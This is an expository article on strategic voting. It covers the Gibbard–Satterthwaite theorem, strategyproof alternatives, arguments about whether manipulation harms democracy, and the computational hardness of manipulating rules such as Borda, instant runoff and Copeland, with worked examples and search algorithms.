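# Strategic manipulation of voting by AI agents

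## Strategic voting and the theorem that says it cannot be ruled out

Strategic voting means casting a ballot that misstates one's preferences to get an election result one prefers. Economists and computer scientists also call it manipulation, a technical term that implies no blame. The voter may be a citizen, a committee member or a computer program acting for someone else. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved that under almost every voting rule, some voter in some election can benefit from voting strategically. Since 1989 computer scientists have asked whether a rule can at least make it too hard to compute which ballot would achieve this, a question that matters more when the voter is a computer program.

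Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give an example with three voters and three candidates, a, b and c. The candidate with the most first places wins, and a tie goes to the candidate earliest in the alphabet. Voter 3 likes c best, b next and a least, and knows, or strongly suspects, that voter 1 will put a first and voter 2 will put b first. If voter 3 votes for c, each candidate has one vote and a wins the tie-break, which is the worst result for voter 3. If voter 3 votes for b instead, b wins by two votes to one, which voter 3 prefers to a winning.

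### Voting rules, profiles and ties

A voting rule is a procedure that turns the ballots cast into a winner. In most of the theory, a ballot is a ranking of all the candidates from best to worst, and the full list of rankings in one election is a profile. A ballot is sincere if it states the voter's true preferences. The rule also needs a way to settle ties, which can determine the winner, as in the example above, where candidate a won by alphabetical order. Gibbard (1977) pointed out in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that it makes no sense to ask whether voters can manipulate a rule that allows ties until one knows how ties will be broken.

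Different rules can elect different candidates from the same ballots. In an example with nine voters, four rank a first, b second and c third. Three rank c first, b second and a third. The other two rank b first, a second and c third.

| Rule | How it picks the winner | Winner among these nine voters |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The candidate with the most first places wins. | a, with 4 first places (c has 3, b has 2) |
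| Borda | With m candidates, each ballot gives m−1 points to its first choice, m−2 to its second and so on down to 0. The highest total wins. | b, with 11 points (a has 10, c has 6) |
| Instant runoff | The candidate with the fewest first places drops out, and its ballots pass to the next candidate on them. This repeats until one candidate remains. | a (b drops out, then a beats c by 6 to 3) |
| Condorcet methods | A candidate who beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, the Condorcet winner, wins. The methods differ in what they do when there is none. | b (5 to 4 against a, 6 to 3 against c) |

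Much of the technical literature calls instant runoff the single transferable vote, or STV. Two Condorcet methods also appear often in that literature. Copeland's rule scores a candidate by its head-to-head wins minus losses, and maximin scores a candidate by the support it gets in its weakest head-to-head contest.

Under instant runoff, one of the three supporters of c can change the winner by moving b to the top of its ballot. The first count is then 4 for a, 3 for b and 2 for c, so c drops out, the two remaining c ballots pass to b, and b beats a by 5 to 4. The voter gets its second choice instead of its last. Under Borda, one of the four supporters of a can change the winner by keeping a first but swapping b and c. This takes a point from b, so a and b tie at 10 and the alphabetical tie-break elects a. The voter has "buried" its favourite's main rival under a candidate it likes even less.

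### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by casting an insincere ballot. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed a standing conjecture that no serious rule is strategyproof unless it involves chance. Satterthwaite proved the same result independently in his doctoral thesis. According to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, a journal had by then accepted Gibbard's article, so in 1975 Satterthwaite published a version that tied the result to Arrow's theorem, an earlier impossibility result about combining individual rankings into a collective one.

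The theorem has three conditions. There are at least three candidates, voters may hold any ranking of them whatever, and the rule always returns a single winner. In the formulation of Conitzer and Walsh, any such rule is at least one of the following:

- dictatorial: there is one fixed voter whose favourite wins under every profile;
- imposing: at least one candidate does not win under any profile;
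- manipulable: under some profile, some voter gets a result it prefers by casting an insincere ballot.

The middle option works only if the rule leaves just two possible winners. Endriss (2019), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, notes that the theorem still holds if only three of the candidates can ever win, so barring one candidate out of five does not rule out manipulation. With two possible winners, ordinary majority voting is strategyproof, because voting against the candidate one prefers can never help that candidate win.

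Replacing rankings with another kind of ballot does not help either. Gibbard derived the result from a more general theorem about games in which players may have any set of moves. If there are at least three possible outcomes and no player is a dictator, some player will lack a move that is best whatever the others do. The theorem covers ballots on which voters score candidates or tick every candidate they approve of.

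*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) gives a proof that can be followed without symbols. Suppose that a rule is strategyproof and that every candidate wins under some profile. If a wins, and one voter changes their ballot but keeps a above every candidate it was above before, then a must still win. Suppose b won instead. If the old ballot ranks b above a, a voter who truly held that ranking would gain by submitting the new one. If the old ballot ranks a above b, so does the new one, and a voter who truly held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one. Both cases contradict the assumption that the rule is strategyproof. It follows that a candidate whom everyone ranks first must win. Start from a profile in which this candidate wins, and move the candidate to the top of each ballot in turn. The candidate still wins, however the voters order the rest.

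We now start from a profile in which every voter ranks a first and b last, so a wins. We go through the voters one by one, raising b one place at a time to the top of each ballot. At the end every voter ranks b first, so b wins. At some step the winner changed from a to b, and by the previous argument this can only have happened when b overtook a on one particular voter's ballot, which makes that voter pivotal.

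To show that a needs only the pivotal voter's support, Reny then moves a down everyone else's ballot until it is last or has only b below it, and shows that a still wins. He also places a third candidate, c, above b on every ballot. He then swaps a and b on the ballots where b is still last. The swap can only leave a as the winner or make b win. But b cannot win while every voter ranks c above it, because b would then still have to win after every voter moved c to first place, and c wins that election. So a wins when the pivotal voter ranks it first and everyone else ranks it last, and therefore wins whenever the pivotal voter ranks it first. The same reasoning yields a dictator for each of the other candidates, and these must all be the same person, because two dictators could rank different candidates first. The proof needs a third candidate, so it does not rule out majority voting between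 two.

*Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (Demuynck, 2026) first proves that, with two voters, a strategyproof rule that respects unanimity must always elect the same voter's favourite. It then extends the result to any number of voters.

Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that a profitable insincere ballot exists in at least one possible profile. They did not show how many profiles contain one, how much the voter gains or how the voter could find it, which leaves some hope of protecting elections. In the nine-voter example above, no single voter can gain by voting insincerely under plurality, although plurality is manipulable in other profiles. A single voter is even less likely to change the result of a large election. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) observes that in the American presidential election of 2000, almost certainly no single supporter of the minor candidate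 Ralph Nader could have changed the result by switching to Al Gore. It adds that a successful manipulator generally has to know its own preferences, everyone else's and how the rule works.

### Ways around the theorem and their price

A designer who insists on a strategyproof rule can give up one of the theorem's conditions. The most familiar way is to restrict the preferences voters may have. Suppose the candidates lie along a line, as tax rates and sites along a road do, and as political parties may. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite point on the line and, of any two candidates on the same side of it, prefers the nearer one. With an odd number of voters, the median rule orders the voters by their favourites and elects the middle voter's favourite.

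The nine voters above have single-peaked preferences along the line a, b, c. Four favour a, two favour b and three favour c, so the fifth voter in that order is the median and b wins. A supporter of a who pretends to prefer something further right can only leave the median where it is or move it right, away from a. Likewise, a supporter of c who pretends to prefer something further left can only leave the median where it is or move it left, away from c. Conitzer and Walsh note that this median rule is strategyproof on such preferences and always elects a Condorcet winner.

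Nobody can make voters' preferences single-peaked when they are not. A voter who cares about both taxes and foreign policy may rank the candidates in a way that fits no common line. The organizers could declare such ballots invalid, but Conitzer and Walsh remark that this merely forces these voters to manipulate.

Another concession is to let chance into the decision. Voters then compare lotteries, and a voter's ranking does not always determine whether a change in the lottery is a gain. For a voter who ranks a over b over c with utilities of 3, 2 and 0, b for certain is better than an even chance of a or c (2 against 1.5), but with utilities of 3, 1 and 0 the gamble is better (1.5 against 1). Gibbard therefore counted a rule that uses chance as strategyproof only if voting sincerely maximizes the voter's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits the ranking, however the others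 vote.

Gibbard gives examples of strategyproof rules that use chance, though he himself calls them unattractive. One draws a single ballot at random and elects its first choice. Another draws two candidates at random and lets a majority of the ballots already collected decide between them. Under this second rule, a voter who misstates its preferences can change the result only from the drawn candidate it prefers to the other. Tossing a coin to choose between the two rules is also strategyproof. Gibbard's 1977 theorem shows that nothing much better exists, because every strategyproof rule based on rankings and chance is a lottery over rules that either depend on a single voter or restrict the result to a fixed pair of candidates.

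In the nine-voter example, a random ballot elects a with probability 4/9, c with 3/9 and b with only 2/9. The Condorcet winner, b, is thus the least likely to be elected, while c, whom six of the nine voters rank last, wins one time in three. Random pairs do better here, electing b two times in three, but this advantage shrinks as the number of candidates grows. With ten candidates, the Condorcet winner is in the drawn pair only one time in five. Random pairs can also elect a candidate when every voter prefers the same other candidate, who was not drawn. Gibbard proved that, with three or more candidates, any strategyproof rule that never does this must be a lottery over dictators.

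Gibbard considered such lotteries a grossly defective way for a community to make decisions, whereas Conitzer and Walsh think some of them may not be entirely unreasonable. A club choosing a restaurant every week could accept a random ballot, since luck evens out over the year, but it is harder to imagine a country choosing its president that way.

Some researchers have instead dropped the requirement of a single winner, and several rules that return a set of winners are strategyproof under particular assumptions about how voters compare sets. Most elections need one winner, however. If the organizers add a fixed procedure for picking one member of the set, the combined rule returns a single winner and the original theorem applies again. If they pick at random, Gibbard's later theorem applies.

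### Whether manipulation does harm

The search for strategyproof rules assumes that manipulation is bad, and Conitzer and Walsh give four reasons to think so. The most serious is bad equilibria, in which no voter has reason to change its ballot although the result is poor. For example, voters may desert a well-liked candidate because they expect it to lose, and it then loses because they deserted it. This can happen even if everyone knows that the candidate is popular, as long as they do not know that the others know. Second, even when the result is good, the count no longer shows how much support the deserted candidate had, which makes it harder for parties to choose whom to put forward next time. Third, badly informed voters cast less effective ballots than well-informed ones. Fourth, voters waste effort, because each does better by spending time on tactics even though everyone would be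 better off if nobody did.

Dowding and van Hees argue instead that supporters of democracy should not worry about manipulation. They first address the complaint that manipulation is dishonest, which goes back at least to the eighteenth century. When critics told Jean-Charles de Borda that voters could exploit his points rule, he replied, "My scheme is only intended for honest men." Dowding and van Hees answer that much manipulation involves no dishonesty. A Nader supporter who voted for Gore in 2000 wanted Gore to win, given that Nader could not, and was no more lying than someone who buys beer because champagne is too expensive.

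Dowding and van Hees call a manipulation sincere if the voter moves a candidate to the top of its ballot to get that candidate elected, and could not have obtained a better result. Voter 3 in the opening example does this, and so does the c supporter who lifts b under instant runoff. The a supporter who buries b under Borda does not. Dowding and van Hees then prove that a rule is immune to insincere manipulation exactly when it satisfies top-monotonicity, which means that the current winner still wins if some voters change their ballots and now rank that candidate first, whatever else they change. Plurality has this property, but Borda does not. A variant of plurality that keeps the status quo whenever the leading candidates tie also lacks it, because a voter may back one candidate merely to force a tie with another.

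This is a persuasive answer to the charge of lying under plurality, but it does little to address the harms that Conitzer and Walsh list, none of which depends on dishonesty. Voters who desert a popular candidate because they mistakenly believe it cannot win are manipulating sincerely in this sense, and they still get the wrong winner.

Dowding and van Hees also respond to objections from Satterthwaite's thesis, which held that strategic voting favours the skilled, wastes resources, encourages people to hide their preferences, makes politicians' voting records hard to read and introduces randomness into the result. They reply to most of these that the problem is unequal information, and that the chance to manipulate gives voters a reason to become informed. To vote tactically, a voter has to understand the rule, work out a full ranking and find out what other people think, and they argue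 that a democracy should want citizens to do all three. They therefore see the time spent as part of politics rather than a waste. On hidden preferences, they note that people can deceive one another in a two-candidate race too, for instance by posing as supporters of the front-runner so that its real supporters stay at home.

Strategic voting can also improve the result. The political scientist Nicholas Miller showed that in some parliamentary procedures that take proposals one after another, strategic voting by everyone can lead to results that all voters prefer to those of naive voting. Dowding and van Hees concede, though, that strategic voting may in some cases cause a great deal of inequality, inefficiency or randomness, and that randomness is perhaps the strongest objection to it.

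Much of this argument that manipulation is good for democracy depends on citizens themselves studying the voting rule and one another. A person whose software works out the ballot need not know how the votes are counted or what other voters want. The inequality may also remain, now between people with good software and people without it.

### Why software voters may make it worse

Computer scientists began studying strategic voting early because they were already using votes to settle decisions among programs, such as when several automated agents had to agree on a joint plan. In 2007, Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang's *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* gave three reasons to expect automated agents to manipulate votes more than people do.

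Conitzer and colleagues first pointed out that someone has to write down explicitly how a program decides its vote. An expert needs to do this only once, and can then copy the code into any number of agents, including those representing people who are bad at tactics. The researchers expected rational strategic voting to spread in this way, free of the emotions and irrationality that affect human voters.

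Copying could soften one of the harms, since cheap tactical software would narrow the gap between informed and uninformed voters, but it could also make the results worse. Suppose that, in the nine-voter example under Borda, the supporters of a and of b all run the same code, which ranks the favourite first and its main rival last. The four a supporters now bury b and the two b supporters bury a, while the three c supporters vote sincerely. The totals are 8 points for a, 7 for b and 12 for c. Candidate c wins even though six of the nine voters like c least, and all six used a tactic that can help a voter who uses it alone.

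Conitzer and colleagues also pointed to anonymity. A man whose neighbour knows his views and sees him vote otherwise risks a reputation as a liar, and social pressure may keep him from voting for a cigar factory over a school. An agent voting anonymously over a network faces neither constraint, so it has more ballots to choose from and more ways to manipulate. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also had hand-written voting programs in mind, whereas a language model picks up its habits in training, possibly including a habit of honesty, so we cannot infer from their argument how such a model will vote.

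Their remaining reason was computing power. A program can search through far more possible ballots than a person can, so it is more likely to find one that gets a better outcome than an honest vote. Conitzer and colleagues also looked to computation for a defence. The theorem guarantees that such a ballot exists under some profile, but the designer can still try to choose a rule under which finding it would take even a computer too long.

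## Computational hardness as a protection against manipulation

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed using computational hardness to protect elections from manipulation in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*. They looked for a voting rule whose winner officials could compute quickly, but that would take a voter too long to manipulate. They compared this to cryptography, where a message should be easy for the intended recipient to read and very difficult for everyone else.

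They turned the manipulator's task into a yes-or-no question, which later work calls the manipulation problem. Given the voting rule, the other voters' ballots and a chosen candidate, can the manipulator cast a ballot that makes that candidate win? A voter who wants the best available result can ask this about its favourite candidate, then about its second choice, and so on. In the destructive version of the problem, the aim is to stop a given candidate from winning.

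Voters seldom know every other ballot. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) explains that researchers assume the manipulator knows them all because this is the most favourable case for manipulation. If manipulation is computationally hard even then, it should also be hard in more realistic conditions.

### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with its size, which here means the number of candidates and voters. A method is polynomial if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. For a problem of size 100, a method that needs the square of the size takes 10,000 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly. A method that needs 2^100 steps would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Researchers therefore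 treat polynomial methods as practical, although one with a very high power can also be too slow to use.

The manipulation problem usually seems slow to solve but has answers that are easy to check. If someone claims that a certain ballot makes a particular candidate win, we can add it to the others and count. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give us one for every problem in NP, and it is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

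To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, one shows how to quickly translate every case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new problem with the same answer. This translation is called a reduction. Anyone who could solve the new problem quickly could then also solve the known one quickly.

### An easy case: one manipulator under Borda

Bartholdi and colleagues first found that many familiar rules give no such protection against a single voter. Their greedy algorithm builds the ballot from the top down:

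1. Put a first.
2. For the next place, look for a remaining candidate that can stand there without preventing a from winning, and put it there.
3. Repeat until the ballot is full. If at some point no remaining candidate fits, no ballot makes a win.

Suppose three other voters in a Borda election have cast the ballots b-a-c, b-c-a and a-c-b, the manipulator's true order is a-b-c, and ties go to b. Before the manipulator votes, b has 4 points, a has 3 and c has 2. A sincere ballot would tie a and b at 5 points, so b would win. The algorithm puts a first, which gives a 5 points, and tries b second. Since b would then also have 5 points and win the tie, the algorithm tries c second instead. With c at 3 points, a still wins, so the algorithm keeps c second and puts b last. The resulting ballot, a-c-b, gives final scores of 5 for a, 4 for b and 3 for c.

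Under Borda, the algorithm always finds a successful ballot if one exists. Suppose it got stuck although such a ballot exists. Let u be the unplaced candidate that the successful ballot ranks highest. In the next free place on the algorithm's ballot, u would stand above only the other unplaced candidates. The successful ballot also ranks u above all of them, so u would score no more on the algorithm's ballot than on the successful one. Candidate a is first on the algorithm's ballot, so it scores at least as much as on the successful one. Placing u next therefore would not stop a from winning, so the algorithm was not stuck.

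The greedy algorithm also works for any rule that elects the candidate with the highest score, as long as ranking a candidate above fewer of the others never raises its score. Plurality, Copeland and maximin all meet this condition. With 20 candidates there are about 2.4 quintillion possible ballots, but the algorithm needs at most 190 tests.

### Rules that resist a single voter

Bartholdi and colleagues found one rule that defeats this algorithm, second-order Copeland, which breaks ties in the Copeland score by adding up the scores of the opponents each candidate has beaten. Chess federations were already using this rule or something close to it to rank players in tournaments. The order of the other candidates on the manipulator's ballot now affects a's score by changing the scores of the opponents a has beaten, so the manipulator can no longer test one place at a time.

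To prove that the problem is NP-hard, Bartholdi and colleagues constructed elections in which the manipulator's preferred candidate, a, ties with several rivals on the ordinary Copeland score but leads each of them by three points on the second-order score. The elections also contain pairs of minor candidates who are tied with each other, so the manipulator can decide who wins each pair. Each rival has beaten three of these minor candidates and gains a second-order point for each of the three that wins its pair. A rival catches up with a if all three win, so the manipulator has to choose winners that leave every rival with at least one loser among its three.

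This problem is equivalent to a standard NP-complete problem of logic. Each pair corresponds to a statement that can be true or false, and each rival to a condition of the form "at least one of these three must hold". With 50 pairs there are 2^50 combinations, and every known method guaranteed to find a suitable one requires a search that grows exponentially with the number of pairs in the worst case.

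Second-order Copeland is little known outside chess, so the result for instant runoff that followed in 1991 mattered more. Under instant runoff, the greedy algorithm can go wrong at its first step, which is to rank the preferred candidate first. Suppose a voter wants a to win, and that among the other voters, six rank a first, four vote b-c-a and four vote c-a-b. If b and c tie for last place, b drops out. If the voter puts a first, b drops out, its ballots pass to c, and c beats a by 8 to 7. If the voter puts b first instead, c drops out, its ballots pass to a, and a beats b by 10 to 5. Voting for b helps a because it makes b, rather than c, a's opponent in the final round. With more candidates, each elimination affects the next, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly.

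Conitzer and Walsh list three further rules that are NP-hard for a single manipulator:

- Ranked pairs takes the head-to-head results in order of the size of the victory and fixes each one in a final ranking, unless it contradicts those already fixed.
- Nanson's rule repeatedly eliminates every candidate whose Borda score is below the average.
- Baldwin's rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score.

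Conitzer and Walsh observe that rules which eliminate candidates in several stages tend to be harder to manipulate than single-stage rules. For example, a single Borda count is easy to manipulate, but Nanson's and Baldwin's rules, which consist only of repeated Borda counts, are harder to manipulate.

### Two manipulators under Borda

A single voter rarely decides an election, so researchers also study the coalitional manipulation problem, in which several voters choose their ballots together to make a particular candidate win. Two manipulators have more power than one, but they have to coordinate, which can make their ballots much harder to compute.

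*Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) gives a small example in which planning ballots one at a time requires an extra manipulator. Two voters have cast the ballots c-a-b-d and b-c-a-d, so a has 3 points, b has 4, c has 5 and d has none. A coalition wants d to win, and ties go to the coalition's candidate. If its members plan one ballot at a time, the natural first choice is d-a-b-c, which gives the most points to the weakest rival. Now a, b and c each have 5 points and d has 3. The second ballot must give one of the rivals 2 points, raising it to 7, while d reaches only 6, so the coalition needs a third member. But if two manipulators plan together and cast d-b-a-c and d-a-c-b, all four candidates finish on 6 and d wins the tie.

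Davies and colleagues then proved that the problem is NP-hard for two manipulators. They built elections in which both manipulators must rank their candidate first, a harmless candidate second and the most dangerous rival last. The manipulators can choose only the order of the other n rivals, who receive between 1 and n points from each ballot. Each of these rivals has a limit on the points it can receive without overtaking the manipulators' candidate. The limits add up to exactly the number of points that these rivals receive from the two ballots, so the manipulators must bring every rival exactly to its limit.

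If three rivals have gaps of 3, 4 and 5, one ballot can give them 1, 3 and 2 points and the other 2, 1 and 3. If four rivals have gaps of 2, 2, 8 and 8, the manipulators must fail, because the first two rivals would both need 1 point from each ballot, and a ballot gives 1 point to only one candidate. These cases are easy to check by hand, but deciding whether the manipulators can succeed for an arbitrary list of gaps is NP-complete.

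Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger independently proved the same result in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*, and showed that it holds even with only three other voters. The hardness thus comes from the number of candidates rather than the size of the electorate. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) studies elections with only two other voters, one of whom has a weighted vote, and conjectures that the point at which manipulation becomes hard depends on the manipulators' total weight relative to everyone else's.

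Other rules are also easy for one voter to manipulate but hard for two. *Complexity of Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under Some Common Voting Rules* proves that coalitional manipulation is NP-complete under maximin. According to Conitzer and Walsh, Copeland was the first rule for which researchers showed this change in difficulty.

### The limit set by few candidates

All of these results require the number of candidates to grow without bound. With three candidates there are only six possible ballots, and a single manipulator can try them all under any voting rule. Five candidates allow 120 ballots and eight allow 40,320, which a computer can still check quickly. In a typical election for a president or a committee chair, NP-hardness therefore gives no protection against one well-informed voter with a laptop. With 15 candidates there are more than a trillion possible ballots, and trying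 them all becomes slow.

Conitzer and colleagues extended this observation to coalitions whose members have equal votes. It makes no difference which member casts which ballot, so the coalition only has to decide how many members will cast each one. With three candidates, ten manipulators have 3,003 combinations to consider, instead of the 60 million there would be if it mattered who cast which ballot. For any fixed number of candidates, the number of combinations is polynomial in the size of the coalition, so the manipulation problem can be solved in polynomial time if computing the winner also takes polynomial time.

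For coalitions, however, this limit is partly theoretical. With five candidates the polynomial has degree 119, and ten manipulators can combine their votes in about 246 trillion ways. The result shows that NP-hardness cannot protect such an election, but a coalition would still need a better method than trying every combination.

### Weighted votes

Conitzer and colleagues found that manipulation becomes computationally hard again, even with only a few candidates, if some votes count for more than others. Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and a party that votes as a bloc in parliament acts like one voter with a large weight. When manipulators' votes have different weights, their ballots are not interchangeable, because the result depends on who casts which ballot.

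The veto rule gives the simplest proof. Under this rule, each voter vetoes one candidate by ranking it last, and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. The reduction starts from PARTITION, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. Conitzer and Walsh turn any such list into an election with three candidates. If the numbers add up to an even total W, one ordinary voter with weight W−1 vetoes candidate a. For each number on the list, there is a manipulator whose weight is twice that number, and all the manipulators want a to win.

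Suppose the numbers are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. The ordinary voter has weight 5 and vetoes a, and the manipulators have weights 2, 4 and 6, double the original numbers. The manipulators with weights 2 and 4 veto b, and the one with weight 6 vetoes c. Then b and c each receive vetoes with a total weight of 6, while a receives only 5, so a wins. The manipulators can do this because the original numbers split into two groups with equal sums, 1 + 2 and 3.

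The numbers 1, 1 and 4 also add up to 6 but have no equal split. The ordinary voter again has weight 5, and the manipulators have weights 2, 2 and 8. Their most even division puts 4 against one rival and 8 against the other. The rival with 4 against it beats a, which has 5 against it. Every other division leaves one rival with even less against it, and vetoing a would only hurt a's chances.

The same reasoning applies to every list. The manipulators' total weight is 2W, and any group of them has an even weight. If they can split their veto weight equally between b and c, each rival has W against it and a wins with only W−1 against it. If they cannot, one rival has at most W−2 against it and finishes ahead of a. So a can win exactly when the original list has an equal split, and a fast method for manipulating weighted veto elections would also solve PARTITION. The proof does not depend on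 how officials break ties, because a never ties for first place.

However, PARTITION is hard only when the numbers are large. One can solve it by going through the numbers one at a time and keeping a list of every total that some group of those seen so far can reach. For 1, 2 and 3, the list grows from 0 and 1 to 0, 1, 2 and 3, and then to every total from 0 to 6. If the numbers add up to W, the list never contains more than W+1 totals, so the method is quick when the numbers are small. Conitzer and Walsh note that a similar method finds manipulations of the veto rule when the weights are small. Faliszewski and Procaccia add that PARTITION is easy to solve in a large majority of practical settings. This theorem therefore gives no real protection to a parliament whose parties have at most a few hundred seats.

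The table gives results that Conitzer and Walsh collected on how hard it is to make a chosen candidate win. "Easy" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists. The last column gives the number of candidates at which the problem becomes NP-hard for a coalition with weighted votes.

| Rule | One manipulator, equal votes | Two or more manipulators, equal votes | Weighted coalition: NP-hard from |
|---|---|---|---|
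| Plurality | easy | easy | never |
| Veto | easy | easy | 3 candidates |
| Borda | easy | NP-hard | 3 candidates |
| Maximin | easy | NP-hard | 4 candidates |
| Copeland | easy | NP-hard in some versions | 4 candidates |
| Instant runoff | NP-hard | NP-hard | 3 candidates |
| Baldwin | NP-hard | NP-hard | 3 candidates |
| Nanson | NP-hard | NP-hard | 4 candidates |
| Ranked pairs | NP-hard | NP-hard | 5 candidates |

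Plurality has no computational protection against manipulation, because manipulators can do no better than vote for the candidate they want to elect. Among rules that give points for ballot positions, it is essentially the only one that is easy for weighted coalitions to manipulate when there are three or more candidates. Stopping a candidate is often computationally easier than electing one. Under Borda, veto, Copeland and maximin, a weighted coalition can work out in polynomial time how to make a given candidate lose, but under instant runoff and Baldwin's rule this is also NP-hard with three or more candidates.

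### Rules engineered to be hard

A designer who wants manipulation to be computationally hard can try to add that hardness to a voting rule that lacks it. In *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard*, Conitzer and Sandholm did this by adding a single elimination round before the ordinary count. Candidates are paired, the one that more voters prefer in each pair advances, and the original rule then chooses among the remaining candidates. Voters submit one ranking, which is used in both stages.

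Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this pre-round makes plurality, Borda and maximin NP-hard to manipulate for a single voter with an unweighted ballot. Their proof uses elections in which many pairs are tied before the manipulator votes. The manipulator's ballot then settles each tied pair separately, and every combination of survivors produces a different contest in the second stage. As with second-order Copeland, choosing the right combination amounts to solving a logic problem.

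The difficulty also depends on when the officials announce the pairs. If they announce them before the vote, the problem is NP-hard. If they draw the pairs at random afterwards, the manipulator must find a ballot that gives its candidate a high enough chance of winning across all draws. This is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. If they draw and announce pairs while still collecting parts of the votes, the manipulator needs a plan for every possible sequence of announcements, and the problem becomes PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

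The pre-round may change who wins even if everyone votes sincerely. In the nine-voter example used earlier to compare voting rules, plurality elects a. With a pre-round it elects b, the Condorcet winner, whichever two candidates meet first. Many people would call this an improvement, but Elkind and Lipmaa point out in *Hybrid Voting Protocols and Hardness of Manipulation* that removing half of the candidates by a different criterion may defeat the purpose of the original rule. A pre-round can even elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below a particular rival, if that rival lost to a third candidate in the pre-round.

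Elkind and Lipmaa therefore generalized the idea to hybrid rules, which use one rule to eliminate some candidates and another to choose among the rest. They proved that a few rounds of Borda elimination followed by plurality are NP-hard to manipulate, although each rule is easy to manipulate on its own. In their proof, the manipulator's favourite has several strong rivals and many minor ones, each of whom would take first-place votes from some of the strong rivals. The manipulator can decide which minor candidates survive the first stage, but only a fixed number can survive. It has to choose minor candidates that together weaken every strong rival, which is another well-known NP-complete problem.

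A hybrid of a voting rule with itself can be hard to manipulate. Borda elimination followed by a fresh Borda count among the survivors is NP-hard to manipulate, and plurality repeated after each elimination is instant runoff. But an extra stage does not always help, because a hybrid that begins with plurality elimination is almost as easy to manipulate as its second rule.

Conitzer and Walsh also describe more artificial constructions. One converts the candidates' names into numbers and uses them to choose among several voting rules. Another leaves voters uncertain about which rule will apply. These may be hard to manipulate, but voters would have good reason to distrust a result that depended on how the candidates' names were spelled. A few rounds of elimination are much easier to justify, since voters already accept them in instant runoff.

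### The effect of ties

A single manipulator can change the result only if the election is close to a tie, so a small change in how officials break ties can turn manipulation from an easy computational problem into a hard one. Under Copeland, the greedy algorithm works with a simple tie-break, but the problem is NP-hard with the second-order tie-break. Under Borda, a single manipulator can find its best ballot in polynomial time if officials choose at random among the tied candidates. The problem becomes NP-hard if they instead draw one ballot at random and elect whichever tied candidate it ranks highest.

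Conitzer and Walsh report that the difficulty of manipulating Copeland with weighted votes and three candidates depends on how draws are scored. Making a coalition's candidate the only winner is NP-hard if a drawn head-to-head contest earns no points, but takes polynomial time if a draw earns any other number of points up to the value of a win. Such results suggest that the hardness sometimes comes from a small technical detail and not from anything that would hinder a manipulator in an ordinary election. The result for instant runoff is more robust. Manipulating it is NP-hard under every tie-breaking method, because the proof can use elections without ties.

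### A guarantee about the worst case only

If a voting rule is NP-hard to manipulate, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case of the manipulation problem unless P = NP. But the cases a manipulator actually meets may still be easy, as Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged in 1989. They would have preferred a rule that was reliably hard to manipulate, as a good cipher is hard to break, but thought the complexity theory of the time could not prove that a rule had this property.

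Bartholdi and colleagues replied that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a worst-case result too. The comparison is fair, but it does not help someone protecting an election, who can tolerate an occasional threat but not a defence that works only occasionally. They also conceded that real elections might be small enough, or people's preferences regular enough, for manipulation to be easy, and that fast methods which usually succeed would make their idea less useful in practice. They regarded these as empirical questions and invited others to look for such methods.

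## Algorithms that find manipulations of hard voting rules

The NP-hardness proofs use unusual elections. In some, dozens of minor candidates form exactly tied pairs, and in others the manipulators' weights have to split exactly in half. In an ordinary election, a manipulator can try an exact algorithm, which is always right but may take a long time, or a fast one that sometimes misses a manipulation.

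### Exact search under instant runoff

Under instant runoff, a ballot supports only one remaining candidate at a time. All a manipulator can do in any round is save the candidate who would otherwise drop out, since supporting anyone else leaves the elimination unchanged. Conitzer and colleagues built an algorithm on this observation. It simulates the count and leaves the manipulator's ballot open for as long as possible:

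1. Find the candidate, x, who would drop out without the manipulator's vote.
2. Add the manipulator's vote to x. If x is still last, x drops out and the ballot stays open.
3. If another candidate, y, is now last, follow both possibilities. In one, the manipulator lets x go and keeps its ballot open. In the other, it supports x, y drops out, and the ballot stays with x until x drops out too.
4. When one candidate remains, record that candidate as a possible winner.

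In the earlier example, six voters rank a first, four vote b-c-a, four vote c-a-b, and b loses ties for last place. Without the manipulator's help, b drops out, and c then leads a by 8 to 6 and wins whatever the manipulator does next. If the manipulator saves b, c drops out and a wins. The algorithm therefore finds that the manipulator can elect a or c but not b, and that it should rank b first to elect a.

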